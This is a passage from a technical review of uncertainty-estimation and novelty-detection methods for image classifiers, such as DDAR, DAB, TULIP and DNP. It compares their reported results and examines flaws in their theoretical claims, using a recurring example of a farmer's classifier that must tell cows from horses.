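The density accounts for most of the improvement in calibration, and the penalty accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. Prediction takes almost exactly as long as it does with an ordinary network.

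Bui and Liu state that their guarantee of distance awareness applies to distances between features, not between inputs. Even this guarantee is weaker than their theorem suggests, because the proof treats the density as a single bell curve. If the data form two separate clusters, the average distance to the data can be the same in the gap between them as on the clusters, as the earlier example showed, but a good density model assigns the gap a much lower density. The model then behaves sensibly but does not meet the definition, which requires uncertainty to be a function of average distance.

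### Learned prototypes

Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024) drop the Lipschitz constraint in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*. Their method, DDAR, learns 64 or 256 reference vectors, called prototypes, and describes each picture by the cosine similarity between its features and each prototype. An exponential function then sharpens these values. As in DUQ, uncertainty is the distance to the nearest class centre. Two loss terms are meant to keep the prototypes different from one another and stop the network from relying on a single one. As printed, the first term rewards similar prototypes, which is presumably a sign error.

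They justify dropping the constraint with a theorem about random Gaussian inputs. The less a function can stretch distances, the more tightly its values cluster around their mean, and they conclude that small Lipschitz constants increase feature collapse. But multiplying all the features by 0.01 makes the stretch factor a hundred times smaller without changing which pictures lie closer together. Collapse comes from shrinking some distances much more than others, which a lower bound limits.

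Zhang and colleagues' proposition that DDAR preserves distances has a more basic flaw, because it states only an upper bound, which a constant function would also satisfy. The prototype layer gives the same output for some different inputs, such as the feature vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0), which have the same angle to every prototype. The upper bound also fails near the origin. With (1, 0) as the prototype, the vectors (ε, 0) and (−ε, 0) give outputs of 0.37 and 2.72 for any ε > 0. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a deep theoretical understanding of collapse.

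DDAR performed about as well as its strongest competitors. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC for house numbers was 0.829, compared with 0.763 for an ordinary network, 0.821 for SNGP and 0.832 for an ensemble of ten. On the chatbot requests that Liu and colleagues used, DDAR and SNGP both scored 0.969, and DDAR was slightly more accurate (97.5% compared with 96.6%).

### Distance to a codebook

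*A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as data compression. Its method, the distance aware bottleneck (DAB), turns each picture into a Gaussian distribution over a few features, with its own mean and spread. It also learns a codebook, a short list of Gaussians that together summarise the training set. The loss rewards features that predict the label and stay close to the codebook. Training alternates between updating the network, assigning pictures to codes and moving the codes.

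The uncertainty of a new picture is its average KL divergence from the codes, with more weight on the nearer ones. For two Gaussians with the same spread σ and means μ and m, this divergence is

‖μ − m‖² / 2σ².

A gap of 2 between the means therefore counts as 2 if σ is 1, and as 8 if σ is 0.5. The same gap counts for more where the training data are tightly packed. Plain Euclidean distance between features does not reflect this.

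On CIFAR-10, DAB reached 95.9% accuracy with just 8 features and 10 codes, against 96.2% for an ordinary network. Although the codes had no fixed link to the classes, each one gradually came to hold pictures of mostly one class. A few cat pictures ended up nearest to the code that held mostly dogs, which is a useful warning that the classifier is likely to get them wrong. DAB had an AUROC of 0.930 for ranking wrong predictions above right ones, compared with 0.897 for SNGP and 0.951 for an ensemble of five.

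The table compares the results that the DDAR and DAB papers report for the same task, in which networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect house numbers.

| Results from | Ordinary network | SNGP | Ensemble | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.928 | 0.940 | 0.947 | 0.949 (DDAR) |
| Apostolopoulou and colleagues | 0.956 | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.986 (DAB) |

The ordinary network in the second row beats DDAR in the first, so differences in training matter as much as the method. DAB leads its row more clearly than DDAR does in the first. DAB also detected photographs from CIFAR-100 better than the ensemble did, but by a smaller margin (0.922 against 0.916).

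Apostolopoulou and colleagues also attached DAB to an ImageNet network. On ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 photographs of unfamiliar classes, it reached an AUROC of 0.743, against 0.642 for an ensemble. The comparison somewhat favours DAB, because the collectors of ImageNet-O chose photographs that a standard network confidently mislabelled, and the ensemble's score depends on that kind of confidence. When Apostolopoulou and colleagues froze the network and trained only the added layers, the AUROC was 0.732, so most of the benefit did not require changing how the network computes its features.

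### Who chooses the symmetries?

A quotient distance requires the designer to know the symmetries or learn them from familiar data. A designer who knows them can list them, and the farmer can check whether the list equates any two pictures that should be treated as different. But most changes between pictures taken in a field are not on any such list, because changes such as rain, a turned head or a fence half hiding a cow are not invertible transformations of the pixels.

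Learning the symmetries does not solve this, since the marginal likelihood is higher for symmetries that help predict the training labels. In the odd-and-even test, a 6 is even and a 9 is odd, so a model that ignored half-turns would make mistakes. This may be why the method underestimated the limit of 180 degrees. If the training set contained no 9s, treating a 6 and its half-turn alike would cause no errors on the training labels. The learned kernel could then confuse a 9 with a 6, as the digit reader did, and more pictures of the same digits would strengthen the mistake.

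Learned symmetries are still easier to check than learned features. An engineer can read a limit of 180 degrees and overrule it, but an ordinary classifier has no comparable number describing which changes its features do not respond to.

### What has compression removed?

All three feature-space methods fail under feature collapse. If the network gives a horse the same features as a daytime cow, the horse also has the same density, the same cosines with every prototype and the same divergence from every code.

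Distance awareness in feature space does not rule out feature collapse. An extractor that maps every picture to the same point still meets Bui and Liu's definition, because every new picture is at distance 0 from the training features and its uncertainty is trivially a function of that distance.

Their gradient penalty does not prevent collapse, because it only limits stretching. DAB's loss even pulls the training features towards the codes. It has no term for horses, so a horse lands far from the codes only if the features that identify cows happen to respond differently to it.

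The case for these methods is empirical. Charpentier and colleagues found that shortcuts alone prevented collapse in their small example, and DAB's result with a frozen network suggests that a classifier trained on a thousand classes keeps many differences it doesn't strictly need. A farmer could reasonably start from such a network. Still, the better of the two DAB versions ranked a familiar photograph as more novel than one from ImageNet-O about 26% of the time. We can't tell from the AUROC whether the network had discarded the difference, in which case no codebook would help, or whether the codebook measured it badly.

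## Can one network keep invariant features for prediction and sensitive ones for uncertainty?

If a network gives pictures of a horse and a cow the same features, it must have merged them at some layer, because their pixels differ. Several methods therefore let the last layers discard what the task does not need and estimate uncertainty from an earlier point, where the network still keeps more detail.

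Each layer works only on the output of the layer before it, so an earlier layer always holds at least as much information about the picture as a later one. Earlier layers also hold more nuisance variation. In pixels, the night-time cow was 30 from the daytime cow, and the horse was only 10 from it. Suppose each block of the farmer's network halves differences in lighting, multiplies the difference between cow and horse by 0.7, and keeps ordinary daytime cows about 1 apart. The table gives distances from a daytime cow at different depths.

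| Depth | Night-time cow | Horse |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 30 | 10 |
| After block 3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| After block 5 | 0.94 | 1.7 |
| After block 6 | 0.47 | 1.2 |
| After block 12 | 0.007 | 0.14 |

A detector that flags distances above 1 catches the horse and accepts the night-time cow only when it uses the output of block 5 or 6. It flags both animals at earlier blocks and neither at later ones. If the factors were swapped, the cow would be farther away than the horse at every depth, so no layer would let the detector flag the horse without also flagging the cow.

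### Internal classifiers at several depths

Benkert and colleagues argued that preserving distance in the output opposes compression. Their method, TULIP, combines several layers. They attach a small classifier after every third residual block and train these internal classifiers together with the main network, giving every classifier's loss the same weight. Each internal classifier ends in a Gaussian process layer like SNGP's. The main network's last layer still makes the prediction.

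For a picture with scores g₁, …, g_K for the K classes, an internal classifier's uncertainty is

u = K / (K + exp(g₁) + … + exp(g_K)).

With two classes, scores of 4 and 0 give an uncertainty u of 0.03, scores of 0 and 0 give 0.5, and scores of −3 and −3 give 0.95. The uncertainty is high when no class gets a high score. A combination head then takes a weighted average of the uncertainties from all the internal classifiers.

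To choose the weights, Benkert and colleagues set aside 10% of the training pictures and ignore their labels. For each one they count how often the predicted class changes from one internal classifier to the next. A picture that the classifiers label "cow, sheep, cow, cow" in order has two changes. Pictures with many changes count as uncertain, and a logistic regression learns to predict this from the individual uncertainties. Its coefficients become the weights, so the method needs no unfamiliar pictures. (As printed, the formula marks pictures with few changes as uncertain, which contradicts the text and is presumably a misprint.)

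Performance depends heavily on the weights. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.946 with fitted weights and 0.840 with equal ones, below the 0.927 of an ordinary network. Without the Gaussian process layers, it was 0.811. Benkert and colleagues also found that the early classifiers alone gave poor uncertainty scores, because their features contain so much information irrelevant to the task.

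### What Proposition 4.1 proves

Benkert and colleagues support the method with a proposition about distances. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two inputs and dₗ(x, y) the distance between their representations in layer l. The proposition states that, if the first layer never merges two different inputs, there are weights rₗ for which

r₀ d₀(x, y) + r₁ d₁(x, y) + … + r_L d_L(x, y) = d(x, y).

The proof writes each layer's distance as the previous layer's distance times a ratio ρₗ(x, y). The sum then equals d(x, y) times

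C = r₀ρ₀ + r₁ρ₀ρ₁ + … + r_Lρ₀ρ₁…ρ_L,

and the proof chooses the weights so that C = 1. But the ratios depend on x and y, so weights that give C = 1 for one pair of inputs generally give something else for another pair.

If the weights can differ for each pair of inputs, the claim is trivial, because setting r₀ = 1/ρ₀ and every other weight to 0 satisfies the equation for any network whose first layer maps the two inputs to different points. Finding that r₀ requires the input distance, which the sum was supposed to recover.

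If the weights must be the same for all pairs, the claim is false. One counterexample is a first layer that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1, as the common activation function leaky ReLU can do. This layer never merges two inputs. The inputs 1 and −1 are both 1 away from 0, but after this layer they are 1 and 0.1 away. If every later layer multiplies its input by a constant, the weighted sum is a fixed number R times the first layer's distance. Matching the input distances would require R = 1 for the first pair and R = 10 for the second.

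A weaker statement holds with fixed weights. If the first layer satisfies the lower bound with factor L1, r₀ is positive and no other weight is negative, the combined distance is at least r₀ · L1 · d(x, y) for every pair. The last layer can then be exactly invariant to nightfall while the combined distance still separates day from night. This avoids the contradiction because the lower bound no longer has to hold for the layer that is invariant. But the combined distance between the night-time cow and the daytime one is still at least 30 · r₀ · L1, which may cause the call that the farmer wanted to avoid.

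TULIP does not compute this sum. Its internal classifiers reduce each layer's features to one score per class (ten for CIFAR-10), then reduce those scores to a single uncertainty value. Two pictures with different features can get the same value at every depth, so even the weaker statement does not guarantee that TULIP separates them.

### What the tests of TULIP measured

The evidence for TULIP is therefore experimental. For networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers trained on CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.851–0.859 to 0.926–0.959, and accuracy rose by about one point. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose by less than 0.02 and accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.7 points. SNGP still detected house numbers better with 50 layers (0.976), but not with 101 or 152. TULIP's networks trained for 400 passes through the data and the ordinary networks for 200, which may account for some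 of the differences. TULIP's internal classifiers also make the model about 50% larger.

House numbers differ from CIFAR photographs in both subject and appearance, so these results do not show which difference the early layers respond to. In several of the other tests, a method can score well by responding to appearance alone. One used corrupted CIFAR-10 test images as the unfamiliar pictures, although all their classes were familiar. TULIP's AUROC was 0.738, against 0.715 for an ordinary network, which Benkert and colleagues count as an improvement. On ImageNet they kept a trained 101-layer network fixed and added the internal classifiers afterwards. The AUROC for corrupted photographs was 0.885, against 0.867 for the network's own confidence. Either gain could simply mean that the farmer gets more calls about cows in fog.

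The CT scans are better evidence, because that test measured whether the uncertainty identifies wrong predictions. TULIP beat the ordinary network in all six combinations of scanning planes, by 0.007 to 0.024. Another method with classifiers at several depths did slightly better than TULIP in two of the six. With a different architecture, TULIP beat the ordinary network in only four of the six.

### Choosing one layer without retraining

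In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) look for a single suitable layer in an already trained network. Neural collapse, which pulls the training images of each class together, usually gets stronger with depth, so they look for the layer just before it sets in.

Each layer undergoes two tests. The first, meant to measure sensitivity, divides the variance of the features within classes by their total variance. The layer passes if this ratio is above 0.2. Suppose a layer has a single feature, with values of 4 and 6 for two cows and −4 and −6 for two sheep. The variance within each class is 1 and the total variance is 26, so the ratio is 0.04 and the layer fails. If the values are 2 and 8 for the cows and −2 and −8 for the sheep, the ratio is 9/34, or 0.26, and the layer passes.

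The second test, meant to measure smoothness, assigns each validation picture to the class with the nearest average features and records the accuracy. Jimenez and Katzfuss choose the layer with the highest accuracy among those that pass the first test. If that layer's ratio is close to 0.2, they also use the next layer.

An intermediate layer's output can be very large (131,072 numbers per picture in their 50-layer network), so they compress it first. To measure novelty, they fit one Gaussian per class to the compressed features, as DDU does. To make predictions, they fit a linear classifier with uncertain weights to the same features. They note that this amounts to cutting off the end of the network, so their predictions no longer use the most invariant features.

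In 50-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 with spectral normalisation, the variance ratio stayed above 0.2 until the last layers. Without it, the ratio fell below 0.2 earlier, but some layers before that point already had centroid accuracy close to that of the full network. Cutting an unnormalised network at such a layer may therefore provide much of the benefit of spectral normalisation without retraining.

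The method's predictions remained good on a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 95.8% against 96.0% for the original network. The method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.023 to 0.005, while spectral normalisation reduced it only to 0.022.

There is much less evidence on detecting novelty. The only test used handwritten digits as familiar data and clothing as unfamiliar data. With an 18-layer residual network, the ordinary features already reached an AUROC of 0.99, and neither spectral normalisation nor the new method changed that. But the new method raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 1.0 in a VGG-16, an older architecture without shortcut connections. Digits and clothing are so different that these results are weak evidence of how well the method would separate similar classes, such as horses and cows.

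Neither test of a layer uses unfamiliar pictures. In the example that passed, a horse with a feature value of 8 would be indistinguishable from a cow. The spread from 2 to 8 might also come entirely from lighting, in which case the layer passes because it separates day from night. The compression step could discard what distinguishes the horse, because it keeps the directions in which familiar pictures vary most, and the horse may differ in a direction in which cows and sheep hardly vary.

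Jimenez and Katzfuss's illustration has the same problem. They trained small networks on pairs of numbers whose label depends only on the sign of the first number, then changed the second number of one point. The last layer before the output still separated the changed point from the original under a tight cap, but only an earlier layer did under a looser one. They count this separation as sensitivity, although the change does not affect the label. By this standard, a layer that doesn't distinguish day from night has lost information it should have kept.

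### The best layer depends on what is new

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how well every layer of a network detects different kinds of unfamiliar pictures. Their score is the energy, which for a layer with activations a₁, a₂, … is

E = −log(exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + …).

A high energy computed from the class scores means that no class fits well. Energy computed from other layers has no such interpretation, and in some layers it was lower for unfamiliar pictures than for familiar ones. For each layer, Guglielmo and Masana treated either high or low energy as the sign of an unfamiliar picture, whichever gave the better AUROC. They then used the test pictures to pick the best hidden layer, which a farmer could not do. The table gives the AUROC for an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10.

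| Score | Similar new classes | Very different pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Class scores | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| Best hidden layer, chosen with the answers | 0.903 | 0.960 |
| All layers, nearest-neighbour distance | 0.851 | 0.890 |
| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 0.665 | 0.876 |

The last two rows describe detectors that a designer could build in practice. Both collect the energies of all the layers into one vector and measure its distance from the training vectors, and on average both did worse than the class scores alone. Even using the answers to choose the best hidden layer did not always help. Across three families of architecture and four training sets, that layer beat the class scores in 16 of 24 comparisons, and in only 4 of 8 with a vision transformer.

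The best layer also depended on the kind of change. For new classes, the best layers were on average late in the network. For corrupted pictures of familiar classes, several early layers did well. Guglielmo and Masana expected this because early layers encode edges and simple colour statistics. On brightened pictures, the AUROC was 0.565 for the class scores and 0.830 for the best hidden layer. On fog, it was 0.713 and 0.967.

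They count these increases as better detection of covariate shift. A farmer whose classifier still recognises a cow in bright sunlight would prefer the 0.565, because it means the detector barely responds to the sunlight. The difference between early and late layers is the most direct evidence here that using earlier layers increases the response to appearance. It also limits the method of Jimenez and Katzfuss, because familiar pictures alone cannot reveal the best layer if that layer depends on which unfamiliar pictures will turn up.

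Guglielmo and Masana also tried to keep both invariant and sensitive features in one network. They trained the hidden layers to give low energy to familiar pictures and high energy to a sample of unfamiliar ones from ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting very different pictures rose from 0.849 to 0.985, but accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.2%. Detection of corrupted pictures did not improve consistently. The method also requires examples of unfamiliar pictures in advance.

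### A global path and a local path

*Distance-informed Neural Processes* describes a model, DNP, that has two branches instead of two depths. A neural process makes each prediction from the input and a small set of labelled examples, called the context. In DNP, the global branch averages the encoded examples into a single summary of the task, and the local branch compares the new input with each example separately.

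Only the local path is meant to preserve distances. It turns each input into a vector u, and a penalty applies to any of its weight matrices with singular values outside the range from 0.1 to 1. The penalty limits shrinking as well as stretching because the architecture has no shortcuts to prevent shrinking. The limits are loose, since ten layers that each shrink distances to a tenth would together shrink them ten-billionfold. The decoder, the network's final part, receives the outputs of both paths and the vector u.

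The local path gives each example c a weight that falls with its distance from the new input,

weight of c = exp(−‖u − u_c‖ / s) / (sum of the same expression over all the examples),

where s is the square root of the number of features. The paper claims that all the weights approach zero for an input far from the examples, so that the local path falls back on a neutral, uninformative distribution. That cannot happen, because the weights always sum to 1. In fact they depend only on the differences between the distances. With 256 features, s is 16, and two examples at distances 1 and 2 get weights of 0.516 and 0.484. Two examples at distances 101 and 102 get exactly the same weights. The local path's weights therefore do not show that an input is far from everything, and any distance awareness has to come from the decoder's use of u, which nothing in the design guarantees.

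DNP still performed well on CIFAR-10. Its calibration error was 0.011, compared with 0.032 for an ordinary network, at about the same accuracy (92.0% against 92.1%). Its AUPR for detecting CIFAR-100 photographs was 90.6 out of 100, compared with 81.0 for the ordinary network. AUPR is related to AUROC but also depends on the proportion of test pictures that are unfamiliar. DNP took nearly twice as long to make predictions, at 6.7 milliseconds against 3.5.

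Further comparisons show where the improvement comes from:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.1% | 0.032 | 81.0 |
| DNP without the penalty | 92.1% | 0.042 | 87.9 |
| DNP, global path only | 90.4% | 0.046 | 90.6 |
| DNP, local path only | 91.1% | 0.016 | 90.6 |
| DNP | 92.0% | 0.011 | 90.6 |

About 7 of the 10 points gained in detection did not require any distance constraint. Either path alone detected CIFAR-100 pictures as well as both together, so detection does not seem to depend on dividing the work between the paths, which is the motivation for the design. The local path mainly improves calibration. A stricter version that pushed every singular value towards exactly 1 did worse than the looser one on accuracy, calibration and detection.

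All of the unfamiliar pictures came from other datasets, and none showed a familiar class with a changed appearance, so the experiments do not show whether u would place a night-time cow near a daytime one. Because the paper uses Euclidean distance, it proposes distance measures suited to the task as future work.

### Disagreement under harmless changes

Uncertainty can also be estimated without sensitive features. If a change to a picture should not affect a network's answer but does, the network is probably unreliable on that picture. Sahu, Sural and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles*, using a network that draws boxes around pedestrians, vehicles, barriers and traffic cones. After the network detects an object, they alter the object's hue, saturation and brightness several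 times, leave the rest of the scene alone and run the network again. Their uncertainty estimate combines the variance of the confidence with the variance of the box's position and size.

If the confidence is 0.90, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.89 for four versions of an object, the variance is about 0.0001. If it is 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, the variance is 0.1. Sahu and colleagues justify the measure by splitting the variance of the yes-or-no detection Z over random changes θ into two parts:

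Var(Z) = average over θ of Var(Z | θ) + Var over θ of P(Z = 1 | θ).

The first part comes from randomness inside the network and is 0 for an ordinary network, which gives the same output every time. The second part is 0 if the network is invariant to the changes, so any nonzero value measures a failure of invariance.

On 1,484 test images of street scenes, the average variance of the confidence was about four times as high for false detections as for correct ones. For the position and size of the box, it was 6 to 11 times as high. The table shows the effect of discarding detections with high uncertainty.

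| Minimum confidence | Uncertainty filter | Correct detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 3,349 | 938 |
| 0.25 | Strict | 3,186 | 640 |
| 0.01 | None | 4,818 | 1,864 |
| 0.01 | Looser | 4,156 | 908 |

With the looser filter and a very low confidence threshold, the network found 807 more objects than at the usual threshold and made 30 fewer false detections. Sahu and colleagues appear to have tuned the filter on the same test images, so the gain would probably be smaller on new images. The repeated runs are also slow, at five frames a second with a large network.

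Of the methods compared here, this one has the clearest reason not to flag a picture for its appearance alone. It compares the picture with altered copies of itself, not with the training data, so it does not flag a cow at night if the network classifies it as a cow in every colour. It tests whether the network's prediction depends on appearance, which is close to the failure detection that suits the farmer. The designer still has to choose the alterations. Sahu and colleagues, for example, avoid recolouring pedestrians during training because it can produce unrealistic skin and hair.

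Sahu and colleagues do not test their method on unfamiliar classes, where it has an obvious weakness. If the network has learned to ignore colour completely, its answers stay the same under recolouring even when they are wrong. A horse that it labels "cow" in every colour gets an uncertainty of zero. Better invariance to the chosen changes therefore weakens the uncertainty signal, and they train on recoloured objects to improve that invariance.
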